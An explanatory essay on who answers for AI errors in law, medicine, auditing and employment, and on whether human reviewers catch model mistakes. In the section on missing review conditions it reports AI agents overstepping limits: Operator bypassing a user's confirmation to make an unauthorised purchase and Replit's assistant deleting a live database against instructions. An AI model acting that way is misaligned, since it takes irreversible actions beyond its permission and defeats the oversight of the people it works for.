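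The count also doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. If lawyers had used AI for thirty times as many filings in 2025 as in 2024, and the share that led to an entry had fallen by half, the number of entries would still have risen fifteenfold, which is almost exactly what happened. The database is therefore compatible with lawyers becoming more careful, less careful or neither.

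Comparisons within the database have the same problem. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford University, found that 56% of cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 involved the plaintiff's lawyer and 31% the defendant's. Plaintiffs' lawyers may misuse AI more often, or they may face opponents with more time and money to check citations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, but the data can't show this without figures for how many lawyers use each kind. Vaquill also found that only 117 of 587 US entries involving lawyers name the tool. Of those, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

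Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment is $3,000.

The database also covers mostly one kind of error, invented cases, which are easy to find and hard to excuse. A model that cites only real cases but misses the most important one may harm the client more, yet nobody may ever trace the loss to the model. Other professions have fewer public rulings on AI errors, probably in part because their errors are more like a missed case than an invented one.

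### Doctors, auditors and consultants

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, applied a similar principle in 2024 when it advised that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its recommendations. But malpractice liability depends on whether the doctor took reasonable care, so a doctor who had good reason to follow a wrong recommendation may not be liable to the patient. Doctors also often have no way to check a recommendation that is as simple as looking up a rule on a government website.

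Juries may judge doctors partly by what an AI found. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors were more likely to find against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient when they were told how often the AI made mistakes.

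This gives radiologists a reason to go along with an AI that flags a scan, even if they have good grounds to disagree. If the AI would flag the same scan on one run but not the next, a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit could also depend on which run was in the patient's file. The study used hypothetical cases, though, and real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence for longer.

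Auditing is closer to law, because a named partner signs the audit report. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, including advice on how firms should document their tools. In a review published at the same time, it found that the six largest firms didn't formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. A partner at one of these firms would have to answer for work done with tools whose effect on quality the firm hadn't formally monitored.

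Consultants usually have no licence to lose and are accountable mainly through their contracts. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of the fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government and admitted having used generative AI to help produce it (Willison, 2025). The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher found the errors after the government had published the report. But a contract between Deloitte and a department doesn't protect members of the public who relied on the report.

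### Suppliers, employers and insurers

The professional often can't pass the cost on to the company that supplied the model. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's terms of use for individuals requires users to evaluate the output before relying on it, and caps the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. An accountant on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240, however much her client lost because of the £6,000 deposit.

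A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a man that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the man about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts, but its reasoning matches the argument that a model can't be accountable.

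Willison (2026) quotes a broader version of this argument, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If companies could blame the AI, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with systems that also freed them from liability. The argument is strong where the company chooses the system and the customer has no say. It is harder to apply to the accountant, who deployed the model but had much less control over it than its developer.

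The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, will let injured people claim directly from developers in some cases. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a claimant must show that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

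The directive will do little for most errors in this area, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. A patient injured by a defective triage system might have a case, but a furniture company that lost money over a wrong summary would not. Even the patient would face the question of what counts as a defect in a system that its developer expects to be wrong some of the time.

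Insurance usually covers professional liability, but some insurers are moving to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that extends to professional liability. A firm with such a clause in its policy would still be liable to its clients but would have to pay excluded claims itself.

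Sometimes a developer has to explain itself even though no professional used its system for a client. In October 2026, OpenAI answered to an Australian parliamentary hearing for its agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Such a hearing can make a company explain itself in public, but it can't order compensation, so a court or regulator would still have to decide liability.

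### Prescriptions without a doctor's signature

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that would let an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system, run by the health company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Utah's law allows the state to relax certain rules for companies that test AI under its supervision. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system could renew prescriptions in that class on its own. The pilot excluded controlled drugs, such as strong painkillers.

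Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system, so the company and its insurer pay for errors that a doctor would normally pay for. The state can hold the company accountable by ending its permission to operate. But no individual has a licence at stake in each decision any more. This may matter less for prescription renewals than for most medical work, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine and the main danger is missing a change in the patient's condition.

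The arrangement also avoids turning a doctor hired to approve thousands of renewals a day into a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors the doctor had little chance of catching. Making the company liable puts the cost of errors on the party that can measure the error rate and decide how large the pilot should be. But insurance only compensates for harm, and patients depend on the state to notice if the error rate is too high.

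### Does the signing rule change behaviour?

Willison (2025) had hoped the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but admitted two years later that this was naive. Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, counts seven courts that punished lawyers or litigants for AI fabrications in the first six days of August 2026, and quotes a US appeals court's remark that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Courts are responding with harsher sanctions, which suggests judges think the earlier ones failed to deter people.

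Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois partner who put a citation invented by ChatGPT into a brief, even though she had published an article about the dangers of unverified AI. She told the court she knew other partners would review her work, while the lead lawyer said he didn't consider checking cases part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and her $10,000. Another court had also sanctioned her for at least 12 invalid AI citations.

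According to The Straits Times, a law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and, despite knowing by then about the risk of fabrication, filed the result without reading it.

Lawyers may have less incentive to check than the headlines suggest. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to check the citations in a brief and values her time at $300 an hour. If she risked only the median payment of $3,000, checking would be worthwhile only if an unchecked brief had at least a one-in-five chance of leading to that payment. If she also counts lost clients and a damaged reputation and estimates the total at $60,000, a one-in-a-hundred chance is enough. The larger figure is plausible, since one federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March 2026 over a brief with AI-fabricated quotations. A lawyer who has never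 seen a colleague caught may still think the chance is close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that the rule also works, at least on those it directly affects. After the Ayinde case began, Haringey Law Centre told its staff to check every citation from every barrister, Pinsent Masons added safeguards to its AI pilot, and Poulton enrolled on a course about AI. All three were under scrutiny and had an incentive to announce reforms, so their promises are weaker evidence than later filings would be. But the database records only the rule's failures, because lawyers who check their citations in response to *Mata* never appear in it.

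The rule is most likely to change behaviour when the signer can easily find the error, as with an invented paragraph of the insolvency rules. It is much less likely to do so with a missing clause in a lease or a subtle mistake in a diagnosis, because the threat of punishment doesn't make those errors easier to see. For such errors, the rule still establishes whom the client can sue, and it may discourage some professionals from delegating the work at all.

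Courts could test whether the rule works for citations by checking a random sample of filings each year, including unchallenged ones. If the share with false citations fell as the number of sanctions rose, lawyers would be learning to avoid them. If the share didn't fall, bigger fines would mainly determine who pays for the errors.

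## What makes use of AI assistive

Two supervisors at Pinsent Masons approved the letter that quoted an invented insolvency rule, so on paper the firm had used AI only as an assistant. But neither of them had looked up the rule. A person's approval therefore isn't enough to make a use of AI assistive. In assistive use, a competent person judges the output on its merits before it has any effect, and she can do that properly only under five conditions:

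- The output has no effect until she accepts it.
- She could judge the matter without it.
- She can see what it rests on.
- She has time to look.
- She pays no penalty for rejecting it.

A manager or auditor can check all of these conditions by looking at the software's permissions, the reviewer's training, the documents she receives, her workload, and what happened the last time she said no. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that she will read the output, but if even one is missing, she may be unable to judge it properly however hard she tries.

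### When one condition is missing

Suppose the accountant's agent posts corrections and emails clients as it works, then sends her a list every evening. She understands the entries and has the ledger and plenty of time to check them. She can reverse a posting, but she can't take back an email its recipient has already read. Her corrections are useful, but this isn't assistive use because she makes them only after the agent has acted.

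Telling an agent to ask first may not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite cases in which OpenAI's agent Operator bypassed the user's confirmation to make an unauthorised purchase, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The accountant would be safer with an agent that cannot send email than with one she has asked not to.

The same paper mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. The advice had no effect until somebody followed it, but a shopkeeper who has to ask what the law is usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Judging an answer often takes less skill than producing one, so a reviewer doesn't always need to be able to do the whole job. A tenant who couldn't draft a lease can still notice that the rent is wrong. But if an accountant who knows nothing about German tax signs a German tax return that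 a model prepared, she takes the blame for any errors without being able to check for them.

Now suppose the furniture maker gives the model his ledger himself and forwards her only the finished page. She knows how to treat a deposit, but the page shows a single figure for March income, so she can't find the £6,000. She has to accept or reject the page on a hunch.

Lack of time has the same effect. A reviewer with ten minutes for a hundred outputs can check only five of them, even if she is an expert and has every document open.

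A penalty for rejecting is harder to spot because it may not appear anywhere in the software. An employer might require a written explanation for every rejection but none for an acceptance. If each explanation takes half an hour and the reviewer thinks the output has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, explanations take her five hours on average for each error she stops. Penalties can also come from outside the firm. The mock jurors in the study by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues were harsher on a radiologist who missed something an AI had flagged, so a radiologist takes a legal risk by overruling an AI even when she has good reasons.

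### What the law asks of the human

Legislators and regulators have written their own tests of human involvement, for different purposes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses one to decide which software it regulates as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The latest version of the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency applies them.

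The criterion closest to assistive use requires software to be intended to let a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation. The FDA recommends telling her in plain language what information the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data is missing. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can meet the criterion if it shows how the patient's details match published guidelines. In another FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, despite being trained on 100,000 cases, because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or show which factors mattered most.

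Software for urgent decisions also fails the test, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA would not regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical information, but it would regulate one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not made clear when a decision counts as time-critical.

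The FDA's test also concerns what the software is designed to allow rather than how the clinician uses it, so software can qualify for the exemption even if a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. Software that fails the test isn't banned, but the agency can regulate it as a device.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

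The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to let a company avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, an applicant could face an agency that hadn't formally decided anything and a lender that couldn't explain the score. Under the ruling, the score's influence on the decision matters more than a person's formal approval, but the court didn't set a threshold for "strongly".

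Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. She must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any evidence. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But for most high-risk systems, it doesn't require the overseer to judge each output before it takes effect. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

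Illinois took a stricter approach to therapy in 2025. Its law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating therapeutically with clients, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan or recommendation that AI generates. The licence requirement addresses the reviewer's competence, and the approval must come before the plan or recommendation is used. But the law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a therapist with many plans to approve could perhaps comply by skimming them.

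California's new law on dismissals formally took effect on 30 September 2026 and will apply from July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't primarily rely on the system.

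The law doesn't define "primarily", and it lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system records a worker as idle during hours when the worker's scanner was broken. A manager who checks only the scanner records will find the same idle hours and may confirm the mistake. The manager could interview witnesses or read the worker's evaluations, but the law doesn't require it.

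According to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), the March version of the bill required an independent human investigation whenever a system had assisted the decision. By June, the bill required such an investigation only if the employer had primarily relied on the system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The final law requires only corroboration.

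The table compares these texts with the five conditions. "Partly" means that a law covers only some cases or asks for something weaker.

| Condition | FDA test | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect until accepted | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Reviewer could judge without it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer can see its basis | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
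| Time to look | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| No penalty for rejecting | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these laws expressly protects a reviewer who refuses to approve a decision. California bans retaliation against employees who assert their rights under the law, but the ban doesn't expressly cover a manager who refuses to corroborate a dismissal that his boss wants.

### A draft accepted 99% of the time

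Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company accepts 99% of a model's draft decisions unchanged. If the model gets 99% of them right, a perfect reviewer would also accept 99%. But if it gets only 95% right, five in every hundred drafts are wrong and she changes only one, so she misses at least four of the five errors.

The acceptance rate therefore means little until the insurer measures the model's error rate separately, for example by asking a second handler to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the drafts. A court that followed the SCHUFA ruling might still suspect that the draft was the real decision, because the handler almost always follows it. That suspicion would be unfair to a handler who had studied every claim and found the model nearly always right, but it would justify asking her what she had looked at.

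### A tool that only orders the queue

A program that sorts patients' messages by urgency immediately affects how long each patient waits, even though its role seems modest because a nurse still reads every message and makes every medical decision. If there are 40 messages and each takes ten minutes, the nurse reaches the third after 20 minutes and the thirty-eighth after more than six hours. If the thirty-eighth patient is having a stroke, the nurse will read the message too late to help.

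The FDA accepts software that ranks treatment options for one patient, and a doctor can usually read the whole list before choosing. A queue of patients is different because the patients wait while a clinician works through it. The clinic could make the tool assistive by having the nurse spend a minute on each message before the sorting takes effect. That would take 40 minutes, which may be acceptable for routine messages but not in an emergency department.

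### A summary with invisible omissions

A reader who has only a summary can't judge what it leaves out. An article on Mondaq describes how the problem can get worse when a firm uses AI at every stage of its advice. The model summarises a technical note for internal review, rewrites it for the client, and condenses it again for the client's board. Each version may be a reasonable summary of the one before, but the qualifications gradually disappear. For example, "No tax is due if the company keeps the building until April" could become "no tax is due".

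If each rewrite had a 10% chance of dropping that condition, the condition would have only a 66% chance of surviving four rewrites. A partner who compared the board paper with the previous draft might find nothing wrong, because the condition could have disappeared two drafts earlier. She would have to compare the paper with the original note. The firm could also keep a short, separate list of assumptions and attach it to every version for her to check.

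Using AI to summarize a document is assistive if the reader has the original and time to consult it. If she asked for the summary because she has no time to read the original, she is delegating the choice of what matters.

### An agent that asks before every step

A programmer who approves a coding agent's every step may not be able to judge what she is approving, even though this arrangement seems to meet the requirement that nothing happens until a person accepts it. If the agent asks 200 times a day and she takes 15 seconds each time, she spends 50 minutes approving commands but sees only one command per request. When the agent asks to delete a folder, she may not be able to tell from the request whether it has already copied the folder elsewhere, which would make the deletion harmless rather than disastrous. Every rejection also stalls the work, which gives her a small reason to approve.

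She could judge the work better if the agent made all its changes in a separate copy of the program and she reviewed them together, with the test results, before they went live. She would still need to approve each step that can't be undone, such as sending data to a customer. Reviewing everything at the end can also fail, because nobody can properly judge thousands of changed lines in ten minutes.

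### How reliable an assistant needs to be

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If a person reviews its work first, an inconsistent suggestion is annoying rather than dangerous. They think this is why coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. They suggest that organisations could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use.

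They also accept that inconsistency can be useful in an assistant. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use.

The more errors a reviewer misses, the less the review helps. If an agent gets 10% of its work wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors, 2% of the finished work will be wrong. To get that down to 0.1%, she could miss only 1% of the errors. If she approves everything unread, the firm has an autonomous system with a 10% error rate, even if it calls the system assistive.

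A firm can work backward from the error rate it can tolerate to find how accurate the model needs to be. If it can tolerate errors in 1% of its finished work and its reviewer misses a tenth of errors, the model can be wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewer misses half, the model can be wrong only 2% of the time. The firm should therefore base the requirement on the reviewer's measured miss rate, not on the fact that a person reviews the work.

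The position is less convincing as a rule for all autonomous work. Princeton's tracker calls 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automation, and gives customer service and database management as examples. But an agent that sorts the accountant's newsletters into folders could misfile one in ten and still be worth using without review.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

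Rules that allow AI only to assist can also have drawbacks. HR Dive reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a predecessor of the dismissal law in 2025, warning that its "overly broad restrictions" could take away a valuable tool for rewarding good employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges in *SB 947* (2026) that automated systems can make decisions far more efficiently and at far greater scale than people, but says that relying on them for life-changing decisions is potentially hazardous without proper oversight.

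The objection is stronger if the system is also more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose a system gets 20 cases in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer corrects 12 of these errors, but she also overrules the system in 3% of the 980 cases it got right, or about 29. The finished work contains 37 errors instead of 20. Her review would reduce errors only if she overruled fewer than about 1.2% of the correct answers. Review can add errors even if all five conditions hold, because they leave her free to reject good outputs as well as bad ones.

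One answer is to let her object without giving her the final decision. In this example, she would dispute roughly 41 cases, and a second expert could review only those. But that doesn't help where no expert is available, as in Matthias's remote clinic, where requiring human approval would leave patients without a diagnosis.

Defenders of human review can reply that a system that is more accurate on average may still do worse in a particular case, because the reviewer has information the system lacks. The FDA expects clinicians to combine a recommendation with other facts they know about the patient. A manager may know that a worker's output fell because her machine was broken. Some decisions also require a person to give reasons, even if a machine would be right more often. A dismissed worker can reasonably want someone who can explain the decision and change it.

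None of this justifies requiring a human reviewer forever. A regulator could start by allowing only assistive use and relax the rule for particular tasks as evidence accumulates, as Utah planned to do with prescription renewals. If doctors there found no errors in the first 250 renewals of a class of medicine, the error rate would probably be below 1.2%. That evidence might be good enough for a medicine where a mistake means an extra phone call, but it would be weak for one where a mistake could kill the patient.

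## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer with the documents, the time and the authority to reject a model's output can still approve a page that is wrong. The protection she adds depends on the share of errors she misses. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it.

### The ironies of automation

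Automation bias can make people accept wrong output and overlook problems that the system didn't flag. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes aviation research explaining that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. The article also cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat a quarter of the time.

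"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained why automation could make the people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft worse at their job. Designers automate a task because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still rely on them to notice when the machine fails and take over. By then the operators have had little practice, and the situation is often harder than those they used to handle. They also can't pay close attention for long to a display that rarely changes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the most investment in operator training.

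The accountant can spend as long on a page as her workload allows, an advantage over a plant operator, who may have only minutes to act. But if the last forty summaries were right, she has little reason to expect a misplaced deposit in the next one. If she no longer prepares summaries herself, she may also be slower to recognise a mistake.

A less watchful reviewer could cancel out part of a model's improvement, as some invented figures show. Suppose, as before, that a model gets 10% of its summaries wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of the errors, so 20 wrong summaries in every 1,000 reach clients. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer has become less watchful and misses 60% of the errors, 12 reach clients. The number of wrong summaries reaching clients falls by only 40%, although the model makes 80% fewer errors.

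If the model's error rate had fallen only to 4%, and the reviewer still missed 60% of the errors, 24 wrong summaries would have reached clients, which is more than before. Improving a model lets more errors through whenever the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the model's error rate falls.

### Rare errors

Measurements suggest that people miss more when there is less to find, though the increase is probably less steep than in the invented example. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of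 the 15 cancers missed earlier, so those 7 were clearly visible to radiologists who expected to see cancer.

The miss rate therefore rose by a factor of 2.5 when cancers became fifty times rarer. If a reviewer's miss rate for AI errors rose as gradually, a fivefold fall in errors would raise it from 20% to about 29%, not 60%. Clients would then receive about 6 wrong summaries in every 1,000, instead of 12. This is a rough guide, because the radiologists were looking for cancer, not a machine's mistakes. The two settings also differed in more than how common cancer was, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory.

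Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested machine errors directly, but used a simple task and members of the public. In one experiment, 208 people looked for a letter T among similar shapes while simulated software drew a box around its suggestion. The software was right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on the group. When there was no T and the software drew a box around another shape, people only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. Nearly everyone did so when the software was right half the time, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95% of the time.

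The effect was less clear in a follow-up with 587 people, who used software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People again noticed slightly fewer errors on average when the software was more accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance.

When the software failed to mark a T, people found it less than 70% of the time, however accurate the software was. A separate group working without software found about 74% of the Ts. The group with software had stronger track records on the recruitment site, so the comparison probably understates how much the software's misses misled them.

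People can also trust a good system too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified. In the experiment by Matzen and colleagues, 98 people underestimated the software's accuracy and 42 overestimated it. Some loss of vigilance is therefore reasonable, since checking a page that is almost certainly right wastes time, but it is most dangerous when the few remaining errors are serious.

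### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

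Doctors offered ChatGPT advice containing errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some who may never have seen the bad advice.

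Every group in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much of the gap was harm from wrong advice. Some of it may be the benefit the other doctors got from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with none.

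Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A system used in practice would presumably be wrong less often, so the size of the effect may be different there.

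In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin disease. After each question, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

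By the study's counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those and missed the other 61, about two-thirds of its errors. In 44 of the 61, the doctor had already been wrong before seeing CORA's answer, so automation bias doesn't explain most of the misses. In the other 17, the doctor had the right answer and gave it up. A reviewer can therefore have a high miss rate mainly because the questions the model gets wrong are also hard for her.

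Doctors who had been right kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. But the pattern is worrying for assistive use, which depends on reviewers seeing what an output is based on, because sources can mislead reviewers who don't read them critically.

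### What a reviewer adds to a good system

To show that human review of AI work is useful, an experiment must find that people with AI do better than the AI does alone. Finding that people do better with AI than without it is not enough.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them was better alone. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that the combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative tasks. According to MIT Sloan, the combinations were also more likely to succeed when people outperformed the AI. If that pattern holds, human reviewers will add less as models improve.

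This is a demanding comparison, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, but later trials with doctors have given similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

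One possible reason was that the doctors didn't know how to use the model well, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). In a randomised trial with 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors with only conventional resources. The AI alone scored highest, at 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), though the difference from the assisted doctors wasn't significant.

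The study by Chanda and colleagues fits this pattern too. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, and the doctors who had its help were right in 82.6%.

These results undermine the assumption that adding a competent person always improves a good system's output, but they don't justify removing the doctors. Written cases give the model all the information it needs, neatly organized, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to get it from a patient who may be confused or frightened. An average score also gives no special weight to the rare disastrous recommendation that a reviewer is there to stop.

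### Where review has worked better

The Swedish MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, is the best-known evidence that AI and people can work well together. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software scored every scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest scores. In results published in 2025, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual arrangement, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that radiologists had missed, were no more common in the AI group.

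The radiologists' task in this trial differed from the accountant's. They had the whole image, so they could still find a cancer that the software failed to mark. They had also been trained to read such images without help, and the software did one narrow job. The accountant who receives only a finished page may see nothing that reveals the error. However, the trial measured how well the radiologists and software together found cancer, not how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

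Pathologists also see the evidence for themselves. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), they examined lung tissue with and without AI. Their accuracy fell with AI in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% of observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3.1% of decisions.

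The pathology figures are low partly because they are shares of all observations, including those where the AI was right. They imply about 5,300 observations. If the AI was wrong in 1% of them, or about 53, the 12 harmful adoptions would be almost a quarter of its errors. If it was wrong in 10%, the share would be about 2%. Harm was rare in this trial, but this could be because the pathologists were good at resisting bad advice or because they seldom received any.

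### Loss of skill

Bainbridge also predicted that people would lose skills they no longer used. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. A Polish study published in 2025 followed 19 experienced doctors at centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. It examined 1,443 procedures, all done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

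The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. For example, the patients may have been different or the doctors busier. Comparing two periods can't rule this out without a control group of similar doctors who never used the AI.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

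| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences among patients and among doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found that the only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI. Using it seems to have had no lasting effect on these doctors' skills.

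For experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a real fall from 28.3% to about 23%. This is almost as large as the fall in Poland, so the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The AI also didn't improve the experienced doctors' results while they had it. If they largely ignored it, they would have kept practising as before and had little reason to get worse. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after they stopped using the AI, which makes their results particularly uncertain.

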